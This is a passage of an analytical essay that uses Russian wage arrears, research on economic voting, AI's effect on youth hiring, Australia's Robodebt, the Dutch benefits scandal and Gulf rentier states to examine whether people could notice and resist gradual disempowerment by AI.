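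The debts shrank after 1998, mainly for reasons that had little to do with protest. The rouble's collapse that August made Russian goods cheaper than imports, and oil prices recovered soon afterwards, so firms and the government had more cash. Prices also rose by more than 80 per cent in 1998, which reduced the real value of the wages employers owed, so workers bore part of the cost.

### Men who died in middle age

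Russian men were also dying much younger. In *Causes of Declining Life Expectancy in Russia* (1998), Francis Notzon and colleagues reported that male life expectancy fell from 63.8 years in 1990 to 57.7 in 1994. Heart disease and stroke accounted for about a third of the fall. Injuries, including those from accidents, suicides and murders, accounted for about another third.

Researchers at the time suspected heavy drinking, the stress of losing a secure job, worse hospitals, poor diets, pollution and faulty statistics. David Leon and colleagues reported in *Huge variation in Russian mortality rates 1984–94* (1997) that deaths from cancer had hardly changed, which would be strange if the records as a whole were faulty. They thought alcohol was the most likely explanation, partly because deaths had dropped in the mid-1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev restricted alcohol sales, and had climbed again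 after his campaign lapsed. In 2009 David Stuckler and colleagues blamed rapid privatisation, but other researchers reanalysed the data and disagreed.

A widow might know that her husband had been drinking heavily and died of a heart attack at 48, but she could not tell from his death whether he would have lived if vodka had stayed scarce or his factory had stayed open. She would also have struggled to tell how common such deaths had become. Russia's death rate rose by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 1994. By the same arithmetic as for Hurricane Maria, someone with 600 acquaintances would need about nine years to notice a rise of that size. Deaths of men in their forties stand out more, but each seemed to have its own cause, such as a weak heart, a car crash or a fight.

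The dates do not fit the seemingly obvious explanation that unpaid wages caused the fall in Russian men's life expectancy. Wage debts grew between 1994 and 1998, while men's life expectancy recovered to about 61. People can feel two harms at once and still be wrong to think that one explains the other.

### Private trouble and the vote

Voting is much easier than striking, but research on American elections suggests that people often do not connect their own problems with how they vote. In *From Life Space to Polling Place* (1977), Richard Brody and Paul Sniderman used surveys that asked Americans about their most important personal problem and whether the government should help with it. Many thought they should solve the problem themselves. Personal problems affected votes mainly among people who thought the government had some responsibility for those problems.

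Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet went further in *Sociotropic Politics* (1981), finding that Americans whose own finances had worsened were hardly more likely than others to vote against the president's party, but those who thought the national economy had worsened were much more likely to. If that is right, a hard-floor outcome has less political force than the rejoinder assumes, because voters respond to their impression of the country. They get much of that impression from the news, so even people who feel a harm directly may need news coverage of it before it affects their vote.

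Gerald Kramer, another political scientist, thought such surveys were misleading. In 1971 he had estimated from national election results that the president's party would lose about 4 or 5 per cent of the congressional vote if real income per person fell by 10 per cent. In 1983 he explained how this could be true even if surveys showed almost no effect of personal finances. Most changes in a family's income come from events such as illness, promotion or retirement, for which sensible voters don't blame the president. If they respond only to the small part that the government caused, a survey that combines all the changes will show very little effect.

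Better data partly support Kramer. In *Digging into the Pocketbook* (2017), Andrew Healy, Mikael Persson and Erik Snowberg matched a survey of Swedish voters to official records of their incomes. People who seemed from the survey to be voting on the national economy were voting just as much on their own finances. So personal hardship probably matters more than researchers thought in 1981. But voters in Kramer's account still have to work out how much of their hardship the government caused, and many unpaid Russians could not.

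Richter (2006) notes in *Wage arrears and economic voting in Russia* that about half of Russian workers were owed wages when the country voted in the 1996 presidential election. Yeltsin had promised to clear the debts, and he beat the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, by 54 per cent to 40 in the second round. The campaign presented the election as a choice between capitalism and communism, and most of the television coverage favoured Yeltsin. Workers who were angry about their unpaid wages but more afraid of the Communists could not express both opinions with one vote.

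Russia's incumbent won even though half the workforce had a grievance they could recognize without statistics and an opposition candidate had every reason to campaign on it. This is awkward for the critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* who asked what would stop a politician from winning by campaigning against mass starvation. Unpaid wages are much less serious than starvation, though, and starving voters might ignore every other issue.

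### Jobs that young Americans did not get

Unpaid Russians knew that they had done the work, even if they disagreed about other things. The recent decline in American hiring is harder to see, and AI is one of the suspected causes.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It covers firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19 per cent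 lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across all ages grew by about 6 per cent. Young staff also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop in departures was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in barely exposed ones, so the gap came from weaker hiring rather than more dismissals. Base pay hardly changed. Someone already working in one of these offices might have noticed only that fewer new people were joining.

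Office work as a whole has also stopped growing. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report calculates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its trend from 2005 to 2019. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," its researchers wrote. "They're not being hired in the first place."

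White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to about 31.9 million. The other 800,000 of the 1.5 million missing jobs would exist if employment had grown to its trend level of 33.4 million. Most of the loss therefore exists only in comparison with a projection, as with the middle-aged Americans whose death rate should have kept falling, and nobody can feel that part directly.

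### Five explanations for the same rejections

AI is a plausible cause of the gap among young workers. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the decline in the most exposed occupations stayed at about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed.

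Education matters more, since allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the 18 points to 9. Something other than AI might be hurting young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. But AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment might also remove part of AI's effect.

The pandemic also complicates the dates. Compared with the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the rise, but the other 17 took employment below its earlier level, which isn't easily explained by employers correcting for overhiring during the pandemic.

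Other researchers are more sceptical that AI is to blame. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The decline began months before ChatGPT's release, and if the cause had affected beginners specifically, junior advertisements should have fallen faster. The paper also cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason for the decline in early-career employment in Denmark. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in their own data.

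The size of the American gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll records but only about 2 in a large government survey, where it could have been due to chance. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did find, in another national survey, that employment of young people in exposed jobs had declined relative to that of other workers, but the number of young people in those jobs had hardly changed.

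The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and total employment. This is consistent with the Stanford results, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, so even a large effect on them would barely change the total.

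AI has probably reduced hiring of young Americans in some occupations, but nobody knows by how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US say high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the 1.5 million.

### What a rejected applicant can know

A rejected applicant has far less evidence than these researchers. Suppose an employer used to hire 10 of every 100 applicants for a junior post and now hires 8. Ninety would have been rejected anyway, so only two of the 92 now rejected missed out because of the cut. An applicant who gets a rejection email has no way to tell whether she is one of those two.

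She learns a little more from a long search. If she applies to ten such employers and has the same chance as everyone else each time, her chance of getting no offer rises from about 35 per cent (0.9 to the tenth power) to about 43 per cent (0.92 to the tenth power). About one in five of the people who end up with no offer would have had one before the cuts. The other four would not, but all five have had the same experience.

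Even if she learned that she had missed out on a job because an employer cut it, she would not know why. She would get the same email, or none, whether the firm was using AI to draft its reports, struggling with its loans or had hired too many people in 2021. The employer may not know either, if a manager chose not to replace someone who left. An employer with poor sales might also prefer to mention AI instead. Many of the missing jobs were never advertised, so nobody was rejected for them.

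She might learn from friends that half her university class were still looking for work, but not why. To separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, she would have to compare occupations that differ in their exposure to one but not the other. To separate it from the general difficulty of starting a career, she would have to compare young workers with older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made these comparisons with millions of payroll records and still could not settle the question.

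Some politician will probably offer her an answer anyway. Javeline found that people who already blame someone specific are the most ready to protest, but that organisers' efforts make more difference to people who don't. "AI took your job" is also much easier to say than an explanation involving interest rates and the share of graduates. The slogan might well be right. But if it were wrong, restricting AI would not bring the jobs back, and if a rival politician persuaded people to blame immigrants, AI could go on replacing workers without much opposition.

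Governments can help unemployed people without first settling why they can't find work. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. That would help an unemployed graduate whether AI or interest rates had reduced her chances of being hired. But someone has to provide the revenue, and companies that profit from AI can more easily resist paying while the evidence that AI is to blame is in dispute.

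### A debt and a job that never existed

An unpaid Russian miner in 1998 had a contract and an employer who owed him a specific sum. He could prove his loss in court, although he might not be paid even if he won. Australians who received wrongful debts from a government computer system at least had a letter from the agency demanding the money. An American graduate who cannot find work has nothing comparable, because no employer has broken a promise to her or owes her money. If even the miner often could not decide whom to blame, she is much less likely to be able to.

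Unpaid wages are fairly close to a hard-floor outcome. A worker feels the loss on payday without reading any report, but he doesn't go hungry until his savings, potatoes and relatives' generosity run out. A missing job is much further from a hard-floor outcome. The person who wasn't hired may live with her parents or work in a shop, and be disappointed without going short of food. If weak hiring does make families skip meals, it will be years later, and the US federal government has stopped publishing the annual survey that would have shown it.

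She could lose some of her influence long before then. Unpaid Russian miners could stop digging coal, and in 1998 they blocked railways to demand their wages and Yeltsin's resignation, but a graduate who hasn't been hired has no work to withhold. If firms aren't hiring her because of AI, they have also found that they can manage without her, which weakens the bargaining power of the people they still employ. She can still vote, but neither she nor economists can yet say for certain what she should vote against.

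## Australia's Robodebt: hardship produced by an automated system

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, claiming it had overpaid them welfare benefits in earlier years. Many of the debts were false. The scheme became known as Robodebt because a computer calculated the debts with little or no checking by staff. Unlike unpaid Russians, who often could not decide whom to blame, people who received these demands knew which agency wanted the money and how much. The method was also simple enough for an expert to check on paper, but the government still took more than four years to stop using it.

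### Dividing a year's pay by 26

In Australia, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight, so people on benefits report their earnings every two weeks. They report to Centrelink, the benefits agency, which belonged to the Department of Human Services. Robodebt compared these reports with the tax office's separate records of what employers say they paid each person, often as a single total for the whole year.

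Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then claims benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income in each. The tax office's record shows A$26,000 for the year. The system averages this over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have left A$1,000 undeclared in every fortnight she was on benefits.

It then works out what her benefit should have been. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she would appear to have been overpaid A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. With the 10 per cent penalty that the scheme could add, she would owe A$6,435, although she had reported everything correctly. The average also understates her pay by A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked, but she claimed no benefit in those fortnights, so this error doesn't reduce her debt.

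She could clear the debt by proving what she had earned in each fortnight, up to five years earlier. According to the public inquiry's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others did not help. Many people never saw the first letter because it went to an old address, and if they did not reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. By 27 January 2017 it had done this to 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had processed.

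Centrelink staff had compared the same records for years, but they treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and asked employers for details. From September 2016, the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week.

The department knew that averaging was unreliable. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, according to a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department also had a figure that made the system look fairly accurate. About 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt, and critics called the rest a 20 per cent error rate. But the system also raised debts against people who had not replied, so the 80 per cent included false debts,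 and the real error rate could have been much higher.

### Hunger, distress and deaths

The department recovered the money by cutting people's current benefits, taking their tax refunds and hiring private debt collectors, who earned a commission on what they recovered. Some people went without food, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), so an accounting error had led to a hard-floor outcome.

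BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the inquiry knew of at least three people who had died by suicide as a result of the scheme, and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Two of them were Rhys Cauzzo, 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, 22. Officials could not say how many others there were, and the inquiry doubted that anyone could count them reliably.

Cauzzo's mother, Jennifer Miller, learned in mid-2016 that he had received a demand for more than A$17,000 and was very distressed. She told the inquiry that "we didn't know anything about robodebt," according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Anguished mum tells how robodebt let down her late son*. Riotact reports that Madgwick's mother, Kath, worked out what the scheme had been only by following the hearings. Neither woman could tell from her son's death that the same system was pursuing hundreds of thousands of other people.

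Some of the department's staff saw much more. Taren Preston, a Centrelink social worker, told the inquiry that in one day she had dealt with ten people who were contemplating suicide because of a Robodebt notice. Like the undertakers in Puerto Rico, she met many affected people and could see that their cases were connected.

News of the deaths also reached people who could have stopped the scheme. By July 2017 the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their relatives said the scheme had contributed. He did not order a full review. The department examined Cauzzo's case in isolation and mainly checked whether staff had followed procedure. An investigation of that kind could miss faults in the procedure itself.

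### What the letter left out

The woman in the example would know that she had been out of work for half the year, but she could not tell from the debt notice how the department had arrived at A$6,435. She might think that she or her employer had made a mistake. This is an extreme form of mediation, because a government computer had produced a false record of her own past and she needed old documents to disprove it. The inquiry had no doubt that some people paid money they did not owe because they could not disprove the debt.

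Even if she found her payslips and cleared the debt, she would not know whether the error had affected only her. Journalists and campaigners could find out by comparing cases. By December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had identified averaging as the problem and written to the minister about it. But only the department knew how many debts it had calculated by averaging, and only officials had seen the legal advice on whether it was allowed to do so.

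Shame and fear made it harder for recipients to pool their experiences. Ministers spoke about welfare fraud and honest mistakes together, though the royal commission found that fraud was minuscule. When recipients complained publicly in 2017, the government used the media against some of them, and the commission called Tudge's use of information about recipients an abuse of power. Pro Bono Australia reports that many submissions to a Senate inquiry that year were confidential or anonymous, which the inquiry's chair, Rachel Siewert, took as a sign that people felt intimidated.

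Very few of those affected complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government. The Ombudsman's office told Parliament it had received 331 complaints about the automated debts between November 2016 and March 2017. That is about one for every 300 people who had an averaged debt by January. Others complained to the department or their member of parliament instead, but anyone judging the harm by the Ombudsman's complaints would have thought it was tiny.

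### Why the warnings did not stop it

Many people inside and outside the government discovered the error early.

| Date | Event | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | A manual version of the scheme begins | |
| Early 2016 | A compliance officer warns her managers | about 7 months |
| December 2016 | Newspapers report false debts; charities write to the minister | 1 year 5 months |
| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal finds averaging unlawful | 1 year 8 months |
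| 10 April 2017 | The Ombudsman publishes his first report | 1 year 9 months |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advises that averaging is unlawful | 3 years 1 month |
| February 2019 | Madeleine Masterton sues | 3 years 7 months |
| 19 November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averages alone | 4 years 4 months |
| May 2020 | The government promises refunds | 4 years 10 months |

The earliest warning came in late 2014, before anyone had received a demand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging might be unlawful because the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. Officials at the Department of Human Services then removed any mention of averaging from the proposal and told the cabinet that the way they assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7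 billion over five years.

After newspapers reported many false debts, the Ombudsman began investigating. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports that he found the system hard to use and poorly explained, but "capable of accurately calculating the debt". It could do so if people entered their pay for every fortnight, which most had not done. Officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him. When they handed it over, they falsely claimed that they had since changed the scheme to address the lawyers' concerns. For the next two years, ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

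Appeals to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal did not stop the scheme, although several people challenged their debts there and won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It corrected the debt in each case it lost and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so others who received false debts had no way to learn that the department had already lost on the same point.

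Individual victims therefore had some leverage, but it helped only the person who used it, and each successful appeal left one fewer person with a reason to keep fighting. When Masterton took her case to the Federal Court, the department tried the same method again, cutting her debt to zero in the hope of avoiding a ruling.

In a second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced "significant progress" in carrying out the first report's recommendations. The draft had included a section on whether the scheme was legal, but the Ombudsman removed it after the head of the department asked him to and assured him that the legal position was not uncertain.

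Masterton's case nevertheless forced the department to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September 2019 he advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. A second woman, Deanna Amato, had sued in June, and the government conceded her case. The Senate report *Accountability and justice* raises the question of why averaging ended only after the courts intervened, although evidence of harm had been mounting for years.

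Elections did little to end the scheme. In May 2019, more than two years after newspapers first reported on it, voters re-elected the government that was running it. Perhaps half a million Australians had received false demands, but they were only about 2 per cent of the population, and most voters had other concerns. Labor won the next election, in May 2022, and set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which explained what had happened.

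### Refunds and compensation

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and cancelled the unpaid debts. In November 2020 it settled a class action, which led to another A$112 million in payments. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that the victims' lawyers had not seen, so the victims appealed against the settlement as too small. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

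According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people registered, and the average payment is A$3,800. Most payments will arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Someone who received a false demand in 2016 could therefore wait twelve years for full compensation.

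Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The refunds and both settlements, including legal and administrative costs, total only about A$1.4 billion, so the larger figure apparently includes A$1 billion of cancelled debts, which the government had no right to collect. The scheme still lost money. The Royal Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million before the second settlement, while the government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion by 2022.

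Officials faced few consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The Commission referred neither for prosecution, because some of the evidence, including key admissions, could not be used in a criminal court.

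### The same sequence in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, mostly between 2005 and 2019. If parents made a small error, such as failing to pay their share of the childcare bill, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit, which often came to tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also selected applications for checking with a self-learning model that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

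Parents knew they were in debt but often could not find out what they had done wrong. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to several hundred families who used the same childcare agency in Eindhoven. The Dutch national ombudsman criticised this in August 2017 and recommended compensation. Journalists and two members of parliament then showed that the problem was much wider. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government promised each victim at least 30,000 euros. The government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the most seats again two months later. By 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

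In both the Australian and Dutch cases, families felt the harm early but each had only its own paperwork, officials withheld information, and the cause persisted for about two years after the first official criticism. In Australia, the Ombudsman helped shield the scheme from criticism and a court case ended it. In the Netherlands, the ombudsman was right in 2017, but the highest administrative court kept approving the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Having several independent institutions gives a country more chances to catch an error, but nobody can know beforehand which one will catch it.

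Robodebt's correction lag was about four years and four months, and the Dutch lag was at least five years, counting only from the Eindhoven case. Two scandals can't establish how long corrections usually take, partly because errors that officials fix within weeks don't become famous, and neither do errors that nobody finds. Both schemes also mainly harmed people with little money or status, and a failure that hit most voters might end sooner. Still, in two rich democracies with a free press, independent courts and regular elections, people were in debt or hungry for years after others had correctly explained why.

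### What more capable AI would change

Robodebt did not need AI. Today, though, the woman in the example could upload her letter and bank statements to an AI assistant, which could probably detect that the department had divided her annual pay by 26. It could also explain the law and write her appeal. This would help people who could not understand the department's website or were too frightened to argue.

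Identifying the error earlier would probably not have shortened the scheme by much on its own. Charities identified it about three months after the automated system's full launch, and lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned of it about two years before that. Most of the delay came afterwards, while officials defended a method they had good reason to think was unlawful.

AI might have helped more by increasing the number of appeals. The department could lose a few cases at the tribunal and quietly correct those debts. If 50,000 people had appealed with the same well-argued submission, the department would have struggled to treat each case as an exception, and the appeals could have cost more than the debts were worth. But a department with its own AI could settle 50,000 cases cheaply, each in private, and keep using the method on people who didn't complain.

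A capable AI system could also have requested fortnightly records from employers, as staff used to do, and calculated most debts correctly.

But such a system's mistakes would be harder to find. Averaging produced the same recognisable error in case after case, so a journalist with twenty letters could see the pattern. A model that used hundreds of facts about each person might make a mistake about one claimant because of an old address and about another because of an unusual employer. Their complaints would have little in common, and officials could plausibly call each one a rare mistake. The Royal Commission warned that complex AI would make it harder to understand where and how a failure had occurred. It recommended that governments open their algorithms to independent experts, which would have exposed Robodebt immediately. To find the faults in a large trained model, an expert might need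 months of testing and access to thousands of people's records.

Robodebt also ran into trouble because it still needed people. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, which made the scheme less profitable. Some employees objected to the work. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a compliance officer who wrote that her managers were asking staff to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". Her managers did not act on such warnings, but staff like her and Preston later told the Royal Commission what they had seen. If AI had answered the calls and reviewed the files, the scheme would have cost less to run and had fewer witnesses.

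## Oil-rich Gulf states: comfort without political power

People felt the loss of the money Robodebt took, but people going through relative disempowerment would stay comfortable as they lost influence, with no hunger to warn them. The closest real comparison is with citizens of the oil-rich Gulf monarchies, especially Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, who have lived well for decades with little say in government.

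### Growth without influence

Relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, includes losing influence over culture as well as over a growing economy. People might make more and better art than ever and still have less influence on culture. The researchers compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now use modern tools and reach wider audiences, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

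The state might also seem to improve, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Anyone reviewing a decision might also need AI to understand it. And because people would pay little tax and do little of the state's work, a government would lose less by restricting their rights.

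The payments that keep people comfortable could make this worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government collected the profits of AI and handed them out, it would gain economic leverage over the people who depended on it.

A lack of political power need not be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count disempowerment as permanent only if humanity has lost any realistic way of regaining its influence, which they think could happen amid material prosperity. Handing decisions to machines does not meet that definition if people can still take those decisions back, though comfortable people have little reason to find out whether they can.

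### Living on oil

In the usual definition of a rentier state, the government lives largely on payments from abroad, such as oil revenue. Only a few people are involved in producing this income, and everyone else distributes or spends it. In 1995 fuel exports were worth 46 per cent of GDP in Kuwait and 34 per cent in Saudi Arabia, according to Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*

Before oil, Kuwait's rulers needed the merchants who owned its pearling and trading fleets. When the ruler raised taxes around 1910, several leading pearl merchants left for Bahrain, and he had to withdraw the taxes to coax them back. After the Second World War, oil gave the ruling family an income of its own. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that the merchants largely gave up their claim to a say in decisions, while the state helped them grow richer.

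Kuwaitis pay no income tax. The state gives them free health care and education, subsidises their food, fuel and electricity, helps them with housing, and employs most of those who work. Saudi Arabia has a similar system, though it has less oil per person. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about 3,500 dollars) and more than a year of free basic food. The Saudi king announced about 130 billion dollars of spending on jobs, housing and other benefits.

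Foreigners make up about two-thirds of Kuwait's population and do most of the work in private firms. The effect on citizens is rather like that of automation, because the economy can run without much of their labour.

Citizens have done well materially. Life expectancy in Saudi Arabia rose from under 50 in 1960 to nearly 80, although this figure includes foreign residents. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) warns that states funded by AI could neglect their people as rentier states do, and wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Some Saudis and Omanis are poor, but most live comfortably, so a state can look after its citizens without depending on their taxes.

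Their political rights have not kept pace. Saudi Arabia bans political parties and has never held a national election. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) scores 36 oil producers on a democracy index from 0 to 1. Saudi Arabia had the lowest score, 0.013 in 1975–78, during an enormous oil boom.

Kuwait has been freer. From 1963 it had an elected National Assembly that could question ministers and block laws, although the emir always chose a prime minister from his own family. But emirs shut the assembly down from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992, and in May 2024 the current emir suspended it again for up to four years.

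### Whether oil is to blame

Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so its government might have been just as authoritarian without oil. The political scientist Michael Ross tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared fuel exports, as a share of GDP, with a country's democracy score five years later, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait did lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale.

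Ross suggested several reasons. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less cause to demand a say, and it can buy support with jobs and benefits. It can also pay for a stronger police force and army. Growth from oil may not bring the education and skilled work that help people organise. His data supported low taxes as a partial explanation. Accounting for how much governments relied on personal and corporate taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent.

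Countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways that no dataset records. Comparing each country only with itself at other times removes the influence of any difference that never changes. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo made this objection central to *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled data going back to 1800, compared countries with their own past, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to prevent democracy. They concluded that at most eight of the 53 countries that relied on such resources might have suffered politically.

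*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replied that most of those two centuries could not reveal the effect. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies took most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the profits themselves. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it.

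Andersen and Ross also objected to how Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries. Many had become more democratic, but so had most of the world. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether oil had slowed their move toward democracy.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that oil has the same effect everywhere. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that the harm to democracy is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They add that the smallest of these distort the statistics. Oil and British protection helped places such as Kuwait survive as separate states, whereas similar sheikhdoms without oil became part of larger neighbours and so never entered the data. When Smith and Waldner corrected for this, they found no evidence of a resource curse.

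Oil probably helps authoritarian rulers keep power, and researchers agree more about this than about whether a general political resource curse exists. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus on a general curse but also find substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. There is much less evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships, which is what the comparison with AI would require for most rich countries.

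### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway is a counterexample. It found a large oil field in 1969 and became one of the richest countries in the world without becoming less democratic. It already had a competent civil service, a constitution more than 150 years old, and universal suffrage, which it had adopted in 1913. Oil companies had to deal with a government that voters could remove.

Norway was also already fairly rich. In Ross's model, a new oil field harms democracy far more in a poor country than in a rich one. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found that oil appeared to harm democracy if they did not account for each country's existing institutions. Masi and colleagues (2024) similarly found that income from resources such as oil tends to weaken a state's ability to raise ordinary taxes, except where institutions constrain the executive.

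Norwegians still pay high taxes. The state puts its oil revenue into an investment fund. Under a rule from 2001, governments are supposed to spend only about as much each year as the fund is expected to earn, now estimated at 3 per cent of its value. Parliament debates how much to take out. Voters therefore have a reason to watch how the government spends money, and they can punish the government at elections.

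Guyana, a poorer democracy, may also be withstanding the political effects of oil. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that oil has not fundamentally changed the country's politics, and they blame the threats to its democracy mainly on winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society. But Guyana began producing oil only in 2019, so its experience is weak evidence.

These cases are encouraging because the countries most likely to grow rich from AI include many established democracies. But Norway still depended on its people. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of GDP, less than a third of Kuwait's share. Norwegians did most of the country's other work and could strike, and the state needed their taxes. Norway shows that good institutions can withstand a large income from oil, but no country has yet tested whether they can withstand an economy that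 needs hardly anyone's work.

### The people who did reach the floor

For many foreign workers in the Gulf, life has been neither comfortable nor safe. In 2022 the Vital Signs Partnership, a group of human rights organisations, estimated that as many as 10,000 migrants from South and South-East Asia die there every year. More than half of the deaths are effectively unexplained, because the certificate says only "natural causes" or "cardiac arrest".

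The best-known dispute is about Qatar, where the Guardian reported in 2021 that more than 6,500 migrants from five South Asian countries had died in the decade after the country won the right to host the football World Cup. The figure covered deaths from all causes and in all kinds of work, though many people took it as the number killed building stadiums. Qatar replied that the number was in the expected range for a population of that size. About 650 deaths a year among well over a million people is indeed a lower death rate than that of young men in India.

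But comparing them with young men in India makes Qatar look too good. Migrants have to pass medical tests before they leave, and those who fall seriously ill often go home and die there, so one would expect few deaths among them in Qatar. A study of Nepali workers who died in Qatar between 2009 and 2017 linked their heart deaths to heat and estimated that better protection could have prevented as many as 200 of the 571. Nobody can say how many migrants the heat and working conditions have killed across the Gulf, because doctors seldom carry out the post-mortems that might establish the cause of death.

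Human Rights Watch reported in 2025 that officials in Saudi Arabia had recorded some deaths from workplace accidents as natural, which could deprive families of compensation. As after Hurricane Maria, relatives might know or suspect the real cause even though it was missing from the death certificate.

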